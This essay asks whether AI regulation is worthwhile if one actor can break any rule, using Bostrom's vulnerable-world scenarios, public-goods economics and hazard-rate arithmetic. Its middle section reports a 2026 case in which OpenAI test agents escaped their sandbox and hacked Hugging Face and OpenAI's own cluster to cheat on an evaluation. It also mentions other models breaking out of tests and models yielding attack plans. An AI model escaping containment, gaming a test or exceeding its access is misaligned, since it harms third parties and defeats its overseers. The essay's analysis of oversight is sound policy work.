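# Can regulation prevent catastrophic AI incidents if a single actor can break any rule?

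## The claim that one violator is enough

AI regulation consists of the laws, treaties and official standards that governments use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns everyday uses such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. A newer part concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies expect these models to make it easier to build biological weapons or attack power grids, and some fear that humans could lose control of the models.

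A common objection to regulation meant to prevent AI catastrophes is that people break laws. If one person with a dangerous AI model can cause a catastrophe, a law that almost everyone obeys still leaves the catastrophe possible, and some people conclude that such a law is not worth having. That conclusion does not follow without an extra premise, and the plausibility of that premise depends on how bad a single violation could be and whether anyone could recover from it.

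### Incidents, regimes and breaches

Legislators in two US states have put numbers on the word "catastrophic". California did so in Senate Bill 53, its law on frontier models, enacted in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

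Lawmakers choose the casualty figure when they draft the law, and they lowered it in both California and New York. California Assembly analyses give it as 100 people in an earlier draft of the state's bill and 50 in a later version. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, at first set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then amended the act, and its definition of catastrophic risk now matches California's, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

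A catastrophic AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars or more. The category includes human extinction, which would claim roughly 160 million times as many victims as California's threshold requires. A claim about "catastrophe" can easily be true at one end of this range and false at the other.

A regime is a set of rules together with the bodies that monitor and enforce them, such as a treaty with inspectors. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects developers' reports of serious incidents, and developers that violate the law can face civil penalties. New York's legislators set up a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, inside the state's Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). New York's regime will start on January 1,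 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A breach is any act or failure that a regulatory regime is meant to prevent, whether deliberate, careless or committed by an AI system itself. Five kinds of actor could commit one.

AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme on AI risk, points out that one well-meaning organisation could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most decision-makers choose well. It may misjudge a model as safe. It may hurry because the first company to deploy expects most of the rewards, while the rest of the world bears most of the added risk. Or it may cut corners to deploy before a less scrupulous rival does.

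A developer abroad may do what the regime exists to stop without breaking any law that applies to it. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, contrasts AI companies with banks. Bank supervisors have leverage because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that dislikes its supervisor can move or publish its model for anyone to use, and the supervisor has no authority over developers in other countries.

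A malicious user can hack or work on weapons with a model that someone else built. A thief or an insider can also obtain a model that its developer never meant to release. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. California's law therefore requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

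The remaining possibility is an AI system that acts against its instructions. This has already happened on a small scale. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* recounts two cases from 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that models under test had got past the controls isolating them and entered another AI company's systems, and Google admitted that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Prosecutors cannot charge software, so any punishment has to fall on the people and companies behind it.

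### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. Someone will eventually break any rule on dangerous AI.
2. One breach can be enough to cause a catastrophic AI incident.
3. So no rule prevents catastrophic AI incidents.
4. So regulation against catastrophic AI incidents is not worth having.

The third line does not follow from the first two. Even if some breach will happen and some breaches would be catastrophic, the breaches that happen may not be the catastrophic ones. For example, a company can break California's rules by reporting an incident a week late without killing anyone. The usual repair is to consider many breaches over time. If, for illustration, each serious breach had an independent 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, ten would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 10 percent, and a hundred would bring it to about 63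 percent. If breaches continue and the odds never improve, catastrophe eventually becomes close to certain.

A larger problem is that "prevent" can mean either making an event impossible or making it less likely. With the same numbers, a regime that cuts serious breaches from a hundred to ten lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 63 percent to about 10 percent, but does not make it impossible. So "no rule prevents catastrophic AI incidents" is a fair conclusion if preventing them means ruling them out, but it is unsupported if preventing them means making them rarer, because the two premises have no bearing on whether rules do that.

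The step from there to "not worth having" is valid if we add the premise that only complete prevention has value. Without that premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a rule that removes most of a danger could be worth a great deal.

People can reject the extra premise without supporting strict rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejects it and argues for lighter regulation. A critical Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), quotes his reason, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Once some risk is acceptable, people still have to settle how much to accept, what trade-offs to make, and who decides.

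### Who has made the argument

The bluntest version of this claim came from a commenter on an online forum about AI safety, who argued that a law gives little protection if one person can defeat it by breaking it once, and that people do sometimes break laws, especially for money and power. The commenter granted that only large companies could afford to train frontier models at the time, but predicted that within a few years an individual could build a dangerously powerful AI on a personal computer. The commenter was unsure what would follow from such a violation, and asked how well governments could detect and stop the resulting system. The comment concluded that AI safety is less a matter of government policy than people suppose, but did not call policy worthless.

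The former British diplomat Carne Ross goes further in *How Power Works*, claiming that neither government regulation nor self-regulation by companies will work. Ross says that software existing in millions of copies cannot be monitored, that states have overwhelming military reasons to compete, and that no central authority can control a system of so many interacting parts. If Ross is right, rules would not even make catastrophe less likely, so the argument would no longer need its extra premise. But this is a much larger factual claim, and Ross mostly asserts it. For instance, Ross calls it all but impossible to regulate the supply of AI chips while noting that one company dominates the market, although control is usually feasible when there is a single dominant supplier.

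Koonin's paper is the most careful recent version of the claim. Koonin considers rules on the use of AI within a country workable, but argues that attempts to restrain the development of more capable AI worldwide fail because inspectors have no physical trace to look for, governments abandon agreements that burden them heavily, and the technology has too many beneficiaries for restraint to last. Koonin describes nuclear nonproliferation as having succeeded in "slowing but not preventing" the spread of weapons. "Preventing" is ambiguous here too, since slowing the spread of nuclear weapons is preventing it in the sense most people care about, and Koonin does count it a partial success. Koonin still favours mandatory record-keeping and incident reports at US companies, along with narrow international agreements on matters such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons.

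Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, lays out a related line of thought in five steps before rejecting the last. In Toner, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the steps are roughly these:

1. AI is becoming more advanced, including in coding and in scientific research.
2. At some point it could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing new bioweapons.
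3. The world contains enough bad actors that some will try.
4. Society is not now able to stop such attacks reliably, and even one could kill thousands or millions of people.
5. The only way to manage the risk is a hardline policy of keeping such models from spreading.

Toner accepts the first four. The fifth is the position of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which, in Toner's summary, proposes tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could be misused, and building technical safeguards into the models. Toner objects that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep a fixed ability out of everyone's hands, a regime would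 have to watch more and more people while catching a smaller share of them.

Toner then notes that many opponents of such controls, especially in the open-source community, stop at this point, arguing that governments should not impose the controls because they would be draconian and would not work. This is almost exactly the futility argument, and Toner replies that the danger still remains. Toner would use the time before a dangerous ability becomes common to strengthen society's defences, and favours limited controls that lengthen that time. Toner's case covers misuse by people, not AI systems escaping control, and if progress is very fast, Toner is not optimistic about humanity's chances even with good preparation.

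Others share the fear of a single violator but call for the most demanding regulation. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a forum post from August 2023, argues that people are safe only if no one can ever build a powerful AI with harmful goals. Because making one company's AI safe does not make another company's safe, the post ranks lasting global limits on hardware or data above technical work on safety. Both those who want unbreakable rules and those who want no rules treat anything short of complete prevention as failure.

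### Futility and nirvana

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman catalogued the standard arguments made against reforms since the French Revolution. One is the futility thesis, which holds that a reform changes only the surface and leaves the underlying problem as it was. In his later book, excerpted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, Hirschman describes it as the claim that reforms fail to "make a dent". He distinguished it from the perversity thesis, which holds that a reform worsens the problem it addresses, and the jeopardy thesis, which holds that a reform endangers something else of value.

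The single-violator argument fits the futility thesis badly. It shows that rules leave part of the problem in place, but they could still reduce it greatly. Ross's version is closer to a true futility argument. Koonin adds perversity, calling some approaches "not merely futile but counterproductive". Hirschman thought it hard to argue both at once, since a measure with no effect cannot also have a bad one. Koonin avoids the contradiction by arguing that the rules would not restrain the states of greatest concern but would restrain their competitors. The economist Robin Hanson's worry is closer to jeopardy. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so a regulator policing a fixed level of AI power might end up overseeing most computing.

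These claims may be true even though they fit a familiar pattern. Hirschman said that groups of any politics use the same arguments when they are out of power. *The rhetoric of reaction redux (2022)* finds that these arguments are often speculation but that evidence sometimes supports them. The pattern is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of how much effect regulation would have.

Harold Demsetz, another economist, identified a different mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). In what he called the "nirvana" approach, people compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and declare the existing one a failure because it is worse. Demsetz wanted economists to compare arrangements that could exist. His original target was Kenneth Arrow's argument that government should pay for invention because free markets would invest too little in it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*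 (2023) compares this reasoning to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other without seeing them skate.

People who make the single-violator argument make the same mistake in the other direction. They prefer no regulation because regulation falls short of perfect safety, but they don't look at how many breaches would happen without it. Demsetz's demand also applies to advocates of regulation, who have to defend the regulators a country could really get, with their limited staff and their dependence on companies for information. In the passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces, Demsetz still allows for measuring each practical option against an ideal and choosing the one likely to come closest.

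Neither diagnosis settles the matter if one failure is irreversible. Hirschman was optimistic mainly because policy-making is repetitive and incremental. Compulsory seatbelts may make a few drivers careless, but they very probably still save lives on balance, and officials can probably notice and correct a measure that does backfire. Nobody would be left to correct a policy after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Demsetz's method holds up better, because a world with a regulatory regime and a world without one are still two real alternatives. But if both face some chance of permanent catastrophe every year for as long as dangerous AI exists, and that chance never shrinks towards zero, catastrophe eventually comes in both, though probably later with regulation. Insisting on complete prevention is then no longer an elementary error, and a defender of regulation has to say what the extra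 time is worth and whether people can use it to reduce the risk.

This difficulty doesn't arise for incidents near California's threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators could still tighten the rules afterward, and having fewer such incidents would be better than having more. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how often a single violation could cause irreversible damage.

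## How much harm a single violation can do

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes in detail how a few people's acts could one day ruin a civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

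The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
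2. Limited global governance. Countries have no dependable way to solve worldwide coordination problems, especially where their vital security interests are involved.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

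### When one success is enough

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, physics works differently, and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments fail to keep the method secret, because other physicists rediscover it, and fail to confiscate the materials, because glass and metal are everywhere. People then destroy many cities out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

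In this story, each bomb destroys one city, and anyone who wanted to destroy hundreds would have to build hundreds of bombs and transport them without getting caught. Civilisation falls because hundreds of people each destroy at least one city. Bostrom thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, provided that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city.

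In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive in that world, although a well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is now. "Moderately easy bio-doom" requires the same team and year of work, but produces a biological agent that kills billions of people after release at a single point. One successful attack is enough to cause that many deaths, and Bostrom expects civilisation in this scenario to collapse within a few years.

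If *n* teams each have an independent chance *q* of success, the expected number of successes is *nq*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams try every year and each has a 10 percent chance. On average one team succeeds each year, and the chance of at least one success is about 65 percent in the first year and about 96 percent within three years. If the teams are building bombs, the world loses roughly one city a year, but civilisation survives. If they are building the pathogen, civilisation is probably gone within a year and almost certainly within three. The damage from each success is the only difference between the two cases, since the number of violators, their skill and the policing are the same.

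Bostrom concludes that a technology can make the world vulnerable by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The single-violator argument depends on extreme harm. A regime that stopped half the bomb teams would save about half the cities, but it would have to stop every pathogen team every year to rule out disaster. Bostrom's remedy for a world like that includes real-time surveillance of everyone.

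People with ordinary motives, and not only the apocalyptic residual, can cause a catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 percent chance of ignition, which would take ten more years of study to resolve. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Expert calculations of this kind do go wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. A company that trains a risky AI model because it expects a rival to do so is in much the same position as Bostrom's imagined project leaders.

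### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have a precise way to ask when one careless party cancels out everyone else's care. Protection against a catastrophe is a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and that one person's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Let *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ stand for the efforts of *n* participants and *G* for the protection that all of them get. Three formulas cover the main cases:

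- Sum of efforts: *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ
- Weakest link: *G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)
- Best shot: *G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the last two in a 1983 article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. If four owners build dykes of 3, 3, 3 and 1 metres, the island is safe only against a 1-metre flood, and raising one of the 3-metre dykes to 5 metres would not change that.

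The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems the same way in *Why Cooperate?*, and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book summarises his examples. Eradicating polio, like eradicating smallpox, is a weakest-link problem, because one country where the virus still circulates can send it back to the others. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country with a good enough missile system can protect everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of efforts, so a country with emissions as small as Monaco's has little effect. In a weakest-link problem, careful countries should spend money on helping the least protected, just as the owner with the 5-metre dyke would have done better to help the neighbour with the 1-metre one. Caparrós and Finus (2016) study international agreements on weakest-link problems in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*.

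The single-violator argument treats all of AI safety as a weakest-link problem. For misuse, this is right about the supply of models. If one developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and that model gives real help with a weapon, the refusals built into every other company's models protect nobody. But someone building a biological weapon also has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, release the agent and avoid arrest. Failure at any of these steps stops the attack, so one strong barrier can make up for several weak ones, which is closer to the best-shot formula. For example, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. That would still protect people after a dangerous model had leaked, although the DNA companies would have a weakest-link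 problem of their own.

For careless development, the right formula depends on the harm. If a careless company mostly causes accidents of limited size, every company that takes more care reduces the total harm, so the sum applies. If one careless company could permanently lose control of an AI system, the minimum applies, but only among companies capable of building such a system. A small firm with a weak model can't cause that outcome, however reckless it is. A rule that reaches only the few leading developers could therefore cover every company that poses this risk, until the falling cost that Toner describes allows more developers to build such systems.

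Inventing a defence is often a best-shot problem. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the world, and one security team can find a software flaw and publish the repair. People still have to take the vaccine and install the repair, so the sum of efforts matters again at that stage. Each government would also rather let another pay for best-shot goods. But a single careful actor can sometimes protect everyone, which the single-violator argument leaves out.

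### Bounded, self-spreading and irreversible harm

The damage from most cyberattacks does not keep growing on its own. The attackers steal data or shut down machines, and the victims remove the intruders and rebuild. One exception was the NotPetya worm, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Even an attack that does not spread could cost a billion dollars and so count as a catastrophic AI incident. But as with the bombs, each attack prevented reduces the total damage.

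The harm from an engineered pathogen would spread by itself. The violator acts once, and infected people pass the disease on. If each case leads to two more, a single case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection. If vaccines, masks or isolation bring the average below one new infection per case, the outbreak dies out. One breach could therefore kill millions, as in Bostrom's bio-doom scenario, but the death toll also depends on what others do after the release. The scenario depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that no response can contain the pathogen in time.

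The premise is strongest for irreversible harm, but the evidence is also thinnest there. The main example is a lasting loss of control, in which AI systems act against human instructions and people can no longer shut them down or correct them. In an essay sceptical of AI doom, Breakthrough Journal complains that the safety debate dwells on extinction at the expense of more plausible disasters. It describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study that tried to rule out ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war, because the world's usable warheads could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people but not everyone. It could not rule out AI systems secretly producing huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases. Breakthrough Journal reasonably asks why an AI able to take over that much industry could not also build more warheads. But harm can be irreversible without causing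 extinction, since people could survive a loss of control and still be unable to undo it.

### What past violators achieved

Some people would cause mass destruction if they could. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, sought both nuclear and biological weapons. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring many more.

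In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher on biological weapons who worked in high-security laboratories. Ivins had the training and access that rules on dangerous materials are meant to keep from everyone else. The harm was still limited because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people. By comparison, a gunman with no terrorist training killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

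These attacks show that people can break the strictest rules and still fall far short of catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. The attackers' main obstacle was technical skill. Aum had money, time and willing scientists but could not turn them into a weapon of mass destruction. If AI supplies the missing skill, the attacks of 1995 and 2001 will be a poor guide to how much harm future attackers can do.

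Terrorists already use AI to become more competent. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire, draws on a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in summer 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had used leading commercial models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, learn how to arm drones, make bombs deadlier and work out why attacks had failed. A former commander said that trial and error can kill you, whereas "AI gives you accuracy." These are former members' recollections, and they don't show how many more people died as a result. The researcher considers none of the uses catastrophic so far, but warns that small gains can add up to new abilities. The article also reports that, in a test, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and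 Grok to produce workable plans for attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid.

In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are mostly cautious about technology, because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose them to the police. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks over the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian note that an attacker would still need practical skill, laboratory equipment and materials for a biological weapon, and that even a group as brutal as the Islamic State has supporters it doesn't want to infect.

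The Boko Haram interviews fit this picture quite well, since the group used AI to get better at the kind of war it was already fighting. But Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for cults and for nihilists who want mass death for its own sake, and these are the people in Bostrom's residual. Most terrorists' caution gives us no reason to expect the same from them. There are few such people, and until now almost none have had the ability to cause mass death. AI could give that ability to more of them, even if the number who want mass destruction stays the same.

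### The Hugging Face incident

Between July 10 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without any person intending it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 AI agents took part, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

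The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data and passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the site's public models and datasets, which many other companies build on. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. From July 13 to July 19, they returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests losses close to a billion dollars.

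Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using AI to sort its security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face told law enforcement and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose AI was behind it. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day and went public on July 21. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

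OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the breach. One of its teams saw a model getting unauthorised internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. The people leading the investigation didn't understand what the agents had been doing, so OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that the version it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The breach took weeks to develop, and ordinary precautions could probably have ended it at several points.

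Breakthrough Journal compares the incident to a test flight, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to find out how it fails. OpenAI had deliberately removed the protections it puts on its commercial products, and its experiments partly support this reading. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would break into computer systems, and the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But unlike a normal test flight, the incident harmed another company, and the damage stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to get a better test result. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar ability soon, and their users may have worse aims.

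OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It withdrew the main model from use, paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff must pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

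Officials had time to respond as well. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and on August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on September 9 and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless", as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported. Hawley says the company knew the agents were misbehaving, but METR's review, which mainly covered one week in July, did not establish when OpenAI found out. Members of Congress also cited the incident to support new bills, including one that would require developers to build "kill switches" into their models, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. By then Anthropic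 had disclosed that its own models had broken out of tests and into outside systems three times.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He brought the suit under a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

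European officials face the question of whether the EU's AI Act applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. The Commission asked them for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* on the Greek site Newsit. Some lawyers argue that the act covers only models already on the market. According to *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* on the Italian site Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

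OpenAI has since asked California to close a similar gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants Senate Bill 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That requirement would cover the kind of test in which this breach began.

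## What a lower risk is worth if it never reaches zero

The monitoring that OpenAI wants California to require would catch some breaches and miss others, as any rule does. Its value depends on how much it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe and how that chance changes later.

### The risk in a single year

If *N* actors can cause a catastrophe, and each has the same independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The same formula applies to the teams building bombs or pathogens.

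If 100 actors each carry a 1 percent yearly risk, the combined yearly risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If a regime leaves only 20 actors with the ability and halves each one's risk to 0.5 percent, perhaps by requiring better safeguards, the combined risk falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. That is less than a sixth of the original risk, even though any of the 20 could still break the rules.

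These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can measure *p* for an event that has never happened, but people can still rule out extreme values. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does this for nuclear war. A risk of 1 percent a day is far too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year, and one in a million a year is too low, because deterrence could then last about a million years. Similarly, 63 percent a year is too high for the present risk of AI ending civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have had only a 2 percent chance of surviving the past four years.

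In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people had the means to end it. The chance that it has ended reaches 50 percent after about 0.7/(*N* × *p*) years. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. The median time to collapse is then 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 such biologists.

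The real number of people who could use a dangerous genetic technique could be higher if someone discovered an easy enough method. As a rough guide, Sotos counted about 180,000 researchers who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one happened would be about four years.

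The benefit of a partial measure depends on the initial risk. Halving the number of actors roughly halves a yearly risk of 1 percent. It cuts a risk of 75 percent to 50 percent, the largest drop in percentage points that halving can achieve. But if 1,000 actors each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, removing half of them only lowers the yearly risk from 99.996 percent to 99.3 percent. The single-violator argument is therefore close to correct about weak rules in an extremely dangerous world, but badly wrong about the same rules in a moderately dangerous one.

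### Constant and falling hazards

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If it stays at 63 percent, a catastrophe is almost certain within ten years. If it stays at 9.5 percent, the risk is about 63 percent over ten years and above 99 percent over fifty. The regime raises the average wait from about a year and a half to about ten and a half years, but if the hazard rate stays constant above zero, a catastrophe eventually happens.

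If the regime's hazard halves every year, from 9.5 percent to 4.8, then 2.4, and so on, the total risk over all future time is only about 18 percent, roughly the same as two years at the starting rate. Civilisation then has an 82 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe, even though the risk never reaches zero.

| | Without the regime | With the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first year | 63% | 9.5% |
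| Risk over ten years, constant hazard | almost 100% | 63% |
| Risk over all time, constant hazard | 100% | 100% |
| Risk over all time, hazard halving every year | 82% | 18% |

The general rule comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the chance of surviving to time *t* as e^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard added up from the start until *t*. If the hazard is constant, *H* grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. If the hazard falls fast enough to keep *H* below a finite limit, the chance of surviving indefinitely stays above zero.

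*Survival Strategies* (2008) applies this to data on hard drives. Someone starts with one copy, adds another each year, and replaces any drive that fails. The data disappear only if all the drives fail in the same year. If each drive has an independent 10 percent chance of failing per year, the risk of losing the data is 10 percent in the first year, 1 percent in the second, 0.1 percent in the third, and so on. The data then have about an 89 percent chance of lasting forever, even though the drives never become more reliable.

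If the hazard falls towards zero too slowly, the chance of survival also falls towards zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first two is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the chance of surviving the first 99 is 1/100.

The hazard could also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents models of economic growth under advanced AI in which faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction if nobody works to reduce it. The number of capable actors may grow as well. Sotos calculates that if that number grew by 1 percent a year, a median survival time of 600 years would shrink to about 190. If the cost of matching a given AI model keeps falling as quickly as Toner describes, the number of people able to misuse such a model could grow far faster. A regime that starts with 20 capable actors would then have to become more effective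 every year to keep the hazard constant.

### What delay can buy

Suppose that researchers will finish defences that end the danger completely in ten years. At a constant risk of 63 percent a year, civilisation has about a 0.004 percent chance of lasting until then. At 9.5 percent a year, the risk under the regime, it has a 37 percent chance. If the defences take fifty years, the chance under the regime drops below 1 percent, and if they never come, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time at either level of risk. The same regime can therefore be worth a great deal or fairly little, depending on whether and when researchers finish the defences.

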